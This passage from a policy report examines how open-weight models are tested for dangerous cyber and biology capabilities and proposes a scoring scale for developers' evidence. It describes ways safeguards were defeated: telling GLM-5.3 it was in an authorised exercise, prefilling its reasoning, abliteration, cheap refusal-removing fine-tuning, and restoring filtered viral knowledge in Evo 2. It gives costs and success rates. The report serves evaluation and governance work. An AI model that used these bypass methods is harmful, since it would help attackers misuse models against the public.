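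The true figure would be of little use to an attacker, who would learn roughly how much spending had failed to bring the model to High. OpenAI published the amount of computing used for the original training, so it doesn't treat all such numbers as secret. OpenAI says in the model card that it clarified its assumptions about "adversarial fine-tuning costs" after reviewers commented, but it put off estimating future costs.

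A developer could report its effort in tokens, training steps or computing power, which Casper and colleagues mention as possible measures of an attack. Staff time matters too, and McCaslin and colleagues include it in a sample answer about an invented team of six full-time researchers who worked for eight weeks. In their standard, they ask for limits that apply during the test, such as the maximum time or number of tokens per answer, but not specifically for the computing used in fine-tuning. A developer could therefore follow the standard closely and still omit the figure that OpenAI omitted.

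The description of the biology data is also incomplete. Wallace and colleagues name four public sources, including WMDP, and describe OpenAI's own data sets in a few words each, but they don't give the size of any of them. They call the data "relatively small-scale", which could mean hundreds of examples or tens of thousands. Publishing the number of examples in each set would reveal nothing about their content.

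Readers need both of OpenAI's documents to understand the test. The paper lists the training data, while the model card gives the number of ProtocolQA questions and how many scientists answered them. McCaslin and colleagues would give no credit for information found only in a second document, because readers can easily miss it. That seems too strict when the two documents came out together and refer to each other, but a single summary would have made the test easier to check.

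OpenAI disclosed more about its testing than about its training. It reported making 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and 30 at each cyber range, and Wallace and colleagues explain how they calculated their error margins. They report 95% confidence intervals for the cybersecurity scores but describe using the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90% of the resampled results. This inconsistency is too small to change OpenAI's conclusion, but outsiders could not have noticed it if OpenAI had published only the scores.

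### Showing the rest to a reviewer

A developer can show the recipe and the harmful data to a reviewer without publishing them. OpenAI shared some of this material with its outside reviewers, but the model card contains no statement from them on whether it supported OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss test. McCaslin and colleagues would require such a statement. METR's later post partly provides one, but OpenAI had to approve the post.

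METR has since been clearer about what it withholds. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This tells readers whether the redacted material mattered to those conclusions without revealing what it is.

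A reviewer can also mark which conclusions depend on non-public evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

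The same kind of statement would work for a fine-tuning test of an open-weight model, although neither project was one. The reviewer could confirm how much compute the developer used, whether it described the data accurately, and whether it reported every full training run. This would require access to the training logs as well as a draft of the paper. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of access to non-public information. A developer should state what its reviewer saw, because "we shared confidential details" could describe any of these levels.

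The reviewer also needs control over what it writes. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose terms much like the publication rule in the previous section. The developer has a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator keeps editorial control. They write about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but these terms would suit a fine-tuning test just as well. SecureBio, which tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss, has a similar policy for its public reports. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, while SecureBio controls the analysis and the writing.

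A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could also be the reviewer. It already tests open-weight models and may be better able than a nonprofit to handle information about weapons. But a government may have its own reasons for keeping findings secret, so the developer would still need permission to publish a signed summary.

### When nobody outside can see the evidence

Some developers may decide not to show certain material even to a trusted reviewer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they should then have to make a weaker claim. Under its proposed rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors would publish their evidence where that is safe and otherwise show it to a confidential panel, with written reasons for each redaction. If they couldn't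 do either, they could still mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

The proposed rule would apply to a paper like OpenAI's because it covers any paper that reports a test of whether a model helps people create biological weapons, however little computing went into the model. Under the rule, OpenAI could have published its scores without showing anyone the recipe, but it would have needed a confidential review to use them as grounds for releasing gpt-oss.

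Vishwarupe and colleagues want the conference to start with at most five confidential reviews a year, because it has neither the secure facilities nor the legal agreements for more. A rater could apply the same principle without a panel by giving less weight to conclusions whose evidence no outsider has seen.

Developers should also publish a list of what they withheld, with the reason for each item and the name of any outsider who saw it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could easily have justified withholding the recipe and the weights. Withholding figures for the compute it used and its criteria for High would have been harder to justify, since neither would tell an attacker how to train the model.

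### Can secrecy hide a weak test?

A developer could run a short, clumsy attack and then cite biosecurity as a reason not to describe it. Low scores from that attack would look the same as low scores from a serious one. Allowing any secrecy might therefore reward the developers that have the most to hide.

The facts most likely to expose a weak attack are mostly safe to publish. They include the amount of compute used, the number of training runs, the learning curves, and the model's general ability before and after training. A developer can't plausibly cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold them. A reviewer can check the recipe and the data.

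Confidential reviewers also sometimes criticise a developer in public. In its May 2026 post on Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". A rater could use such a verdict to distinguish a developer that tested well from one that happened to reach the right conclusion.

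This safeguard depends on the reviewer's independence and on the developer's honesty about what it hands over, since a reviewer can't examine a training run that the developer never mentions. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that few people are qualified to do such reviews and that some of them have ties to the companies. They would exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the previous five years, which would make the pool of reviewers even smaller.

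Some experts cited by the Forum argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the attack failed to make the model dangerous, describing it should help attackers less, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. This argument applies to gpt-oss, because OpenAI concluded that even its best attack left the model below High.

The case for publishing the full recipe is weaker. A method that failed on gpt-oss in 2025 might succeed on a more capable open-weight model in 2026, and OpenAI can't take back a published recipe any more than it can take back the weights. OpenAI therefore had good reason to withhold the exact training settings and its own biology data.

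Developers may also hide alarming results because they fear being sued. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks early. For an open-weight model, this protection would be most useful before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private.

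## What have other open-weight developers tested, and what did outsiders find?

Few other developers have published a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Two of the strongest open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out later that year. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for extra safety testing, but its published results don't include a fine-tuning attack. A month after the weights came out, a competitor reported removing the model's refusals for about $4,400.

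### What developers have published

| Model | Date of evidence | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Adversarial fine-tuning, with both anti-refusal and capability training |
| Meta Llama 4 | July 2025 | No assessment against Meta's own safety framework |
| Mistral's models in general | July 2025 | A framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing |
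| DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3, Z.ai GLM-5 | July 2026 | No description of elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Capability scores only |

These entries describe what developers made public, and developers may also have run private tests. The Institute's entries for Google and Alibaba cover closed flagship models, so they don't show what testing, if any, those companies did on their open Gemma and Qwen models.

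The two July 2025 entries come from Özcan and colleagues, who wrote just before gpt-oss was released. They note that Meta's framework did not commit it to public disclosure, so Meta didn't break a promise by publishing nothing.

Z.ai's model card for its newest model, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on 16 capability benchmarks, three of them in cybersecurity, and gives the software, time limits and number of tasks for each of those three. Z.ai ran the cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, a widely available program that lets a model work through long programming tasks. In this respect, Z.ai may have done more to bring out its model's full ability than OpenAI did with its simpler setup for gpt-oss, although Z.ai allowed no web tools.

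The card contains no refusal rates, no results for a helpful-only version, no test of dangerous biology and no scores after adversarial fine-tuning. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and 130 in six, so an attacker who let the model run for longer would probably achieve more.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access first. It said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Ifeng's *GLM-5.3* and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* both say the weights were published on 28 August, while noze says 25 August.

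Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai. But the delay did depart from usual practice, and it gave Z.ai two weeks in which it could still have kept the weights private.

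It is unknown whether anyone used that time to fine-tune the model for harm. The model card and the launch reports by Axios and by Baptista and Chen don't mention such an attempt, and the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI doesn't settle the question. According to Axios, the partners had access "in controlled environments". If that meant using a copy on Z.ai's servers, they could have tested how well the model hacks, but they couldn't have altered its weights without Z.ai's help.

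The safeguards that Z.ai described to the press fit a hosted model better than a downloaded one. They included screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but anyone who downloads the model gets whatever skills its weights contain. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it couldn't control how people modified the model.

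The licence expressly permits fine-tuning. Ifeng reports that it requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. The requirement may influence a large cloud company but wouldn't apply to a small criminal group.

The delay also didn't cover every version. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's were still due. In a later experiment by Anthropic, Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A developer that tests only its largest model can therefore miss dangerous capabilities in a smaller one.

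### Removing GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, a month after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the three techniques, each of which Anthropic tried 50 times per variant. Telling GLM-5.3 that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, as if it had already decided to help, worked 92% of the time. The third, abliteration, worked every time. It means finding the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals and editing the weights to remove it.

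Abliteration serves the same purpose as anti-refusal training, but the attacker edits the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model. It cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, without lowering the model's score on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of chip time, which Anthropic valued at roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced with the method would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

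An experienced team could therefore skip nearly three-quarters of the computing. Anthropic's figures are also based on a price of $2 per chip-hour. If the chips were H100s rented at the November price of $2.95, the first attempt would have cost about $6,500 and a repeat about $1,800.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and its size seems to raise the cost of attacking it. Weakening the refusals of gpt-oss-120b cost about $9, though that attack was less thorough. In earlier work on a model with 70 billion weights, researchers cut refusals to roughly 1% for less than $200 by fine-tuning it on a single graphics card. Even the highest of these figures is small for an organised group, and most attackers won't have to pay it, since Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

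Z.ai also had time to run such a test. With 64 chips, a team could have done the 2,200 chip-hours of work in about a day and a half, well within the two-week delay. Z.ai may have run a similar test privately. If it did, publishing the refusal rates from before and after fine-tuning would have given attackers very little new information.

Dombrowski and colleagues calculate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its willingness to comply. After the edit, the model's compliance with clearly harmful requests rose from under 10% to between 88% and 98%. If its accuracy stayed the same, its effective dangerous capability rose at least about ninefold, without any capability training.

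Vonk points out that Anthropic sells a competing product and keeps its own weights private, so it gains if readers conclude that open weights are dangerous. Vonk is also sceptical of Anthropic's comparison with Claude, which resisted all of these attacks. Claude resisted two of the three techniques simply because Anthropic's customers can't write the model's reasoning or edit its weights. The findings about GLM-5.3 are easier to trust, because anyone with enough chips can repeat the experiment on the public weights.

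Refusals also hinder people who defend computer systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

### How well GLM-5.3 can attack

Anthropic also measured how often GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release publicly in April because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points by the usual formula. The true margin is probably wider, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

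On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 and Claude Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that GLM-5.3 can do something its predecessor, GLM-5.2, failed to do in the same test.

CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September. Its scores look very different from Anthropic's, mainly because the two organisations count success differently.

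| Tester | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | How the tester counted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 12.1% in two hours, 15.0% in six | Partial credit on ExploitBench, combined over three rounds; one run on ExploitGym |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 9.4% | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| Anthropic | 12.2% | Not reported | Complete attacks only, as a share of all attempts |

The ExploitGym percentages for Z.ai were calculated for this report from its task counts. CAISI's score was higher than Z.ai's on one test and lower on the other, so there is no sign that Z.ai systematically understated its model's ability. The table also shows that a developer that promised not to release a model scoring above 50% on ExploitBench could pass or fail depending on whether it gave credit for partial success.

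According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far but placed it about four months behind the best US models. The UK AI Security Institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2. These estimates come from different tests, but they suggest that the gap is narrowing.

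In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in Irregular's earlier test, though the scenarios may have been different. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

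In the joint assessment by CAISI and the UK institute in July, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 tasks on average. DeepLearning.AI's article cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But within about two months, Anthropic reported complete attacks by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

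The evidence on DeepSeek is older. In September 2025, before V4 existed, CAISI criticised the company's models in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

### What further training added to GLM-5.2

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model. This is the best public evidence of how much skill further training can add to a recent open model.

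The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks completed in two hours rose from 29 to 105. The score on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, rose less, from 77.2% to 84.5%. Z.ai writes in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training.

Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them then grew more than the company had intended. Much of the other training consisted of long software engineering tasks, and Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice environments for them.

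This fits Wallace and colleagues' view that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. Z.ai improved both hacking and long-task skills. Its model's score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Z.ai did not publish a version trained only on security tasks, so nobody can tell how much each part of the training contributed.

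It is unclear how much of this an outside group could reproduce. Z.ai hasn't published the cost in the model card, and building the environments takes skilled engineers. Simple supervised fine-tuning would be much cheaper. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for gpt-oss, training it on 300 million tokens would take:

6 × 40 billion × 300 million ≈ 7.2 × 10^19 operations

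An H100 running at 20% of its top speed would need about 100 hours and cost around $295. This is the writer's own estimate, and it excludes the cost of data and failed runs. The attacker would also need many chips at once, because adjusting all the weights by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight. That comes to about 12 terabytes, the memory of some 150 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips.

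Those requirements may explain why few people seem to have publicly fine-tuned the model. Its Hugging Face page records about 410,000 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 compressed ones. However, an attacker would have no reason to list a dangerous version there.

### Willingness to help terrorists

Most published capability tests cover hacking and biology. In mid-2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested models on a wider range of terrorist activity, including explosives, operational security and attack planning.

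Its pilot benchmark graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt stated an openly harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. The testers asked once and did not follow up or try to trick the model. They judged whether an answer was useful by comparing it with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar amount of time.

About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a search would provide. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway, so counting every warning as a refusal would have made them look considerably safer. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, with the same technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

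Two of the models were versions whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The benchmark mainly measured how readily models help as released. The testers did not train them for terrorism-related tasks, and regard their figures as lower bounds because ordinary users often ask again after a refusal. The ranking is of limited use for deciding whether to publish weights. For example, Falcon3, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, was among the safest in the pilot, but its rank depends on refusals that an attacker could try to remove.

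### Biological models that don't refuse anything

Some open-weight models work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. Evo 2, for example, was trained on DNA and can predict which sequences are likely to occur in nature. Such a model doesn't hold conversations, so there are no refusals to remove. To limit misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans from its training.

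*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a test of whether that protection survives fine-tuning. The three belong to a larger team, with researchers from Scale AI, Princeton and SecureBio, that developed an evaluation called BioRiskEval. It measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations on a virus, and a virus's ability to cause disease.

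The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on a small set of viruses related to those excluded from its original training. They then measured its perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a sequence. After 50 training steps, the model predicted the excluded type of virus about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had originally trained on. The run took less than an hour on one H100, so the computing would cost under $3 at the November price.

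This seems to conflict with the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which language models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The two teams measured different things, and the subject matter may also help explain the different results. Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model can learn about one from another. Facts in scientific papers are often less connected, so a model that has read about one laboratory method may learn little about a second. Developers therefore can't assume that filtering will withstand fine-tuning as well in a DNA model as it did in those language models.

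Evo 2 contained some of the relevant knowledge before any fine-tuning. The team trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal activity. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of ESM2, a model whose developers hadn't filtered the training data. An evaluator who looked only at Evo 2's ordinary output would have missed this knowledge.

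The recovered ability was weak. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2 between the predicted and actual effects of mutations, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. They consider the model too unreliable to be easily weaponised. Their data on the capacity to cause disease covered only one type of virus, so the results may not apply to others. Predicting a property of an existing virus is also much easier than designing a new one and making it in a laboratory.

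## How could a rating score this evidence, and which releases should it cover?

A rater could score each of the four kinds of evidence (attacker budget, elicitation, outside review and disclosure) from 0 to 3. The scale below is an illustration devised for this report, and no rating organisation uses it. A rater would score each risk area separately, because a developer may test its model thoroughly in biology but neglect cybersecurity. Only tests and reviews done before release would earn points.

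| Score | Attacker budget | Elicitation | Outside review | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports no adversarial fine-tuning. | It doesn't explain how it drew out the model's ability. | No outsider took part. | It publishes nothing on this risk area. |
| 1 | It removed refusals but did no capability training. | It names a technique or tool but gives little evidence that it worked. | Outsiders advised on the plan or tested the model with its refusals in place. | It publishes a conclusion without scores, or scores for the released model only. |
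| 2 | It trained the model for the dangerous skill, with methods and data that a professional team could get. | It used several techniques and suitable tools, and showed that refusals were gone. | Outsiders examined the method and tested the fine-tuned model. | It publishes the fine-tuned model's scores, the assumed attacker, and an outline of the methods and data. |
| 3 | It matched the strongest likely attacker and reported what it spent. | It also repeated full training runs, published learning curves for the decisive tests and used the best available software. | They also checked the training logs or ran their own attacks, and could publish without the developer's approval. | It also publishes its thresholds, the number of runs, and a list of what it withheld and why. |

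### Combining the four scores

Adding the scores to get a total would let a developer make up for a weak attack by being open about it. Suppose a company spends $10 on removing refusals and gives the model an easy quiz. It gets 1 for attacker budget and 1 for elicitation. It also lets outsiders check everything and publishes all the details, so it gets 3 for outside review and 3 for disclosure, for a total of 8 out of 12. A second company that seriously trains its model for a dangerous skill and gets 2 on every part would also total 8.

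Averaging has the same flaw. The Future of Life Institute averages its panellists' grades, so Anthropic's overall C+ in July 2026 reflects both a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. Averaging is reasonable for an index that covers many separate subjects. But all four scores here concern a single claim, that the developer knows how dangerous its model could become, and publishing more about a weak attack doesn't strengthen the evidence for it.

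Multiplying the scores helps a little. The first company gets 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, and the second gets 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But a company with 1 for attacker budget and 3 for everything else would get 27 and beat them both.

A simple solution is to cap the total at the weakest part:

overall score = min(budget, elicitation, review, disclosure)

The first company now gets 1 and the second gets 2. The cap also avoids punishing a company twice for one omission. If a company doesn't report how much computing it used, a rater might lower both its budget score and its disclosure score by one point. The sum of the scores would then fall by two points, but the minimum would fall by at most one.

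A drawback of the cap is that improving any part except the weakest does not raise a developer's overall score. A rater should therefore publish the four scores next to the overall one, so readers can see where a developer has made progress.

### Scoring gpt-oss

OpenAI gets 2 for attacker budget in both biology and cybersecurity. It used its best reinforcement learning methods and, in biology, some private data, which would justify a 3. But it didn't report how much compute the attack used, so outsiders can't confirm that the attack matched the seven-figure budget of the attacker it described.

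It also gets a 2 for elicitation in both areas. It cut refusals to nearly 0%, reported scores at several stages, and tried more than one way to raise them. It does not get a 3 because it reported no repeated training runs, published no learning curves for the biology protocol tests, and used fairly basic tools for hacking.

The two areas differ in outside review. Biology scores 2 because METR and others reviewed the method and SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model. Cybersecurity scores 1 because outsiders commented on the method, but OpenAI describes no outside test of the fine-tuned model.

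OpenAI gets 2 for disclosure because it published the scores, the assumed attacker and an outline of the training, but not its criteria for High.

The overall scores are therefore 2 for biology and 1 for cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't arrange an outside test of the cybersecurity model, and a single one would have raised that score to 2.

### Inkling and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and tested them on tasks related to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company found that the altered models performed about as well as existing open-weight models and offered no new help with these tasks. These tests are a welcome addition,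 because in March, before Inkling came out, Casper and colleagues had counted only one release with such tests, gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) only briefly mentions the versions of Inkling with refusals removed. Inkling gets 1 for attacker budget because the company made no other changes to those versions. It gets 1 for elicitation because the company gives no refusal rate for them and doesn't name the tools they used. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and one, FAR.AI, covered weapons and hacking. Outside review also gets 1 because Thinking Machines doesn't say that any of these organisations received the versions without refusals. Disclosure gets 1 because the company published its conclusion about those versions but not their scores.

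Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gets 0 for attacker budget because Z.ai reported no adversarial fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, it gets 1 for each of the other parts because Z.ai tested the released model with a capable programming tool, gave security partners early access, and published the scores. In biology, it gets 0 for every part because its model card contains no dangerous-capability test.

| Part | gpt-oss, biology | gpt-oss, cybersecurity | Inkling, both areas | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity |
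|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker budget | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside review | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Overall score (weakest part) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the scores for each part are added up, GLM-5.3 is only one point behind Inkling, although Thinking Machines reported an adversarial fine-tuning test and Z.ai did not. Using the lowest part score as the overall score makes that difference clear. But it also gives gpt-oss in cybersecurity the same overall score as Inkling, even though OpenAI's attack was much stronger, so readers need to see the separate part scores.

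Most other open-weight models would probably score 0, because most of the model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of the four practices they proposed.

### Where two fair raters could differ

A generous rater might give OpenAI a 3 for attacker budget, since few attackers could match its methods and data. That wouldn't change either overall score, because other parts scored lower.

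The score for outside review of the biology test depends more on how strict the rater is. METR saw results from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, and SecureBio ran its question-based tests together with OpenAI. A strict rater could reasonably give this review a 1, which would lower the overall biology score from 2 to 1. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel go further in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, writing that OpenAI made its decision "without external oversight". They are right about the decision, which OpenAI didn't ask METR to judge, but outsiders did examine the test, so a score of 0 would be too low.

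Raters might also disagree about whether academic peer review should earn credit. Wallace and colleagues published their paper at a leading conference in 2026, months after OpenAI released the weights. The conference's reviewers may have improved the paper, but they couldn't have changed the release decision, so this scale gives no credit for their review.

Thinking Machines could easily resolve the doubt about Inkling by saying whether FAR.AI had access to the versions without refusals and examined how the company made them. If it did both, the score for outside review would rise to 2, but the overall score would still be 1.

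On a four-point scale where the lowest-scoring part sets the overall rating, one disputed judgement can decide the result. Two people could therefore score each release independently and publish both results, with reasons, whenever they differ. The Future of Life Institute keeps its panellists' individual grades confidential, which may make it easier for them to be frank but also hides their disagreements.

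### How much testing a model needs

A translation model that runs on a phone doesn't need the same test as a model that can break into a company's network. In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues recommend more scrutiny for models that are more capable relative to the best closed ones. The last column of the table adds this report's own suggested minimum score on the scale above.

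| Ability compared with the best closed models | What Tse and colleagues recommend | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards | 3 |
| About equal | Standardised evaluation methods and shared safety guidance | 2 |
| Well below | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and community | 1 |

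The result depends on which abilities a rater compares. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) collects developers' own figures for *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a test of command-line tasks. In these figures, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 90.6%, slightly above the closed model Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%, and GLM-5.3 scores 88.2%, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%. A rater who looked only at these scores would put GLM-5.3 in the middle row. But CAISI's cybersecurity assessment placed it about four months behind the best American models, which might suggest the bottom row. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier "in risk-relevant domains", so raters should compare models on tests of hacking and biology.

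A bigger problem is that the best closed models keep improving, so an open-weight model could drop from the middle row to the bottom one within a few months without becoming any less dangerous. A developer could even get a lighter test by waiting.

A fixed minimum would prevent this. If a model might be as capable as the hosted models that developers treat as High, a rater should expect a score of at least 2, however far ahead the newest closed models are. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, because the developer can't monitor or restrict its use. A cautious rater would therefore also apply the minimum to models slightly below High.

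GLM-5.3 would need at least a 2 in cybersecurity under this rule, and it has a 0. Inkling scored lower than GLM-5.2 on most of the tests in its model card, including 63.8% against 82.7% on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. However, the card gives no scores for biological or hacking ability, so an outsider can't tell whether a 1 is enough for Inkling.

### Starting with a cheap test

A rater needs an inexpensive way to identify which models need the expensive test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this under EU law in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models under the AI Act, though they write in a personal capacity.

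EU law requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these requirements to AI evaluations. To be suitable, an evaluation must provide a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It is necessary only if every less burdensome evaluation would be less informative. It is balanced if the burden isn't clearly out of proportion to the information gained.

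One recommendation is to start with cheap tests in which failure is informative, and move on to harder ones if the model does well or the result is unclear. For example, to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, an evaluator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the piece of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the evaluator can stop there. Success is weaker evidence that the model could carry out a real attack, because a real attacker gets no such hint. The evaluator would then use a more realistic test, BountyBench, or the larger and more expensive CyberGym.

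This approach needs two changes for open weights. The evaluator has to remove the model's refusals before the initial test, or a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of ability. The evaluator also needs a safety margin, so that a model that barely fails the initial test still goes on to the next one. Further training can add ability, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Small models and minor updates

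Exempting models below a certain size would be simple. Özcan and colleagues argue against treating models of very different sizes alike. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. They also note that size is an imperfect measure of ability.

Relying on model size to decide exemptions is dangerous. GLM-5.3 Flash is the smaller model in its family, yet it built a working attack on Chrome for about $20. Smaller models are also easier for attackers to run. Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory at full precision, or 600 gigabytes when compressed, far more than an ordinary user has. Many more people could run a small model with the same dangerous skill. An exemption should therefore depend on the results of the cheap test, which costs little to run on a small model.

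Updates need a similar rule. Tse and colleagues call for new tests after a material change, which wouldn't include a corrected licence file. The move from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 clearly qualifies, even though the version numbers make it look like a small step.

Between those extremes, the developer could remove the updated model's refusals and repeat the cheap tests. If the scores are no higher than before, within the margin of error, the model could keep its predecessor's rating. The developer would have to compare each update with the last fully tested model, because small gains over several updates could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a full test.

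### Models built on another company's model

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model could reasonably rely on the original developer's test if it changed the model little. It shouldn't rely on that test if it trained the model on biology, security or long independent tasks, because the original test measured those skills. EU rules make a similar distinction. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider" once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

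If the original model was never scored, a derivative can't inherit a score from it. A start-up that builds on an untested model should at least remove the model's refusals and run the low-cost tests itself.

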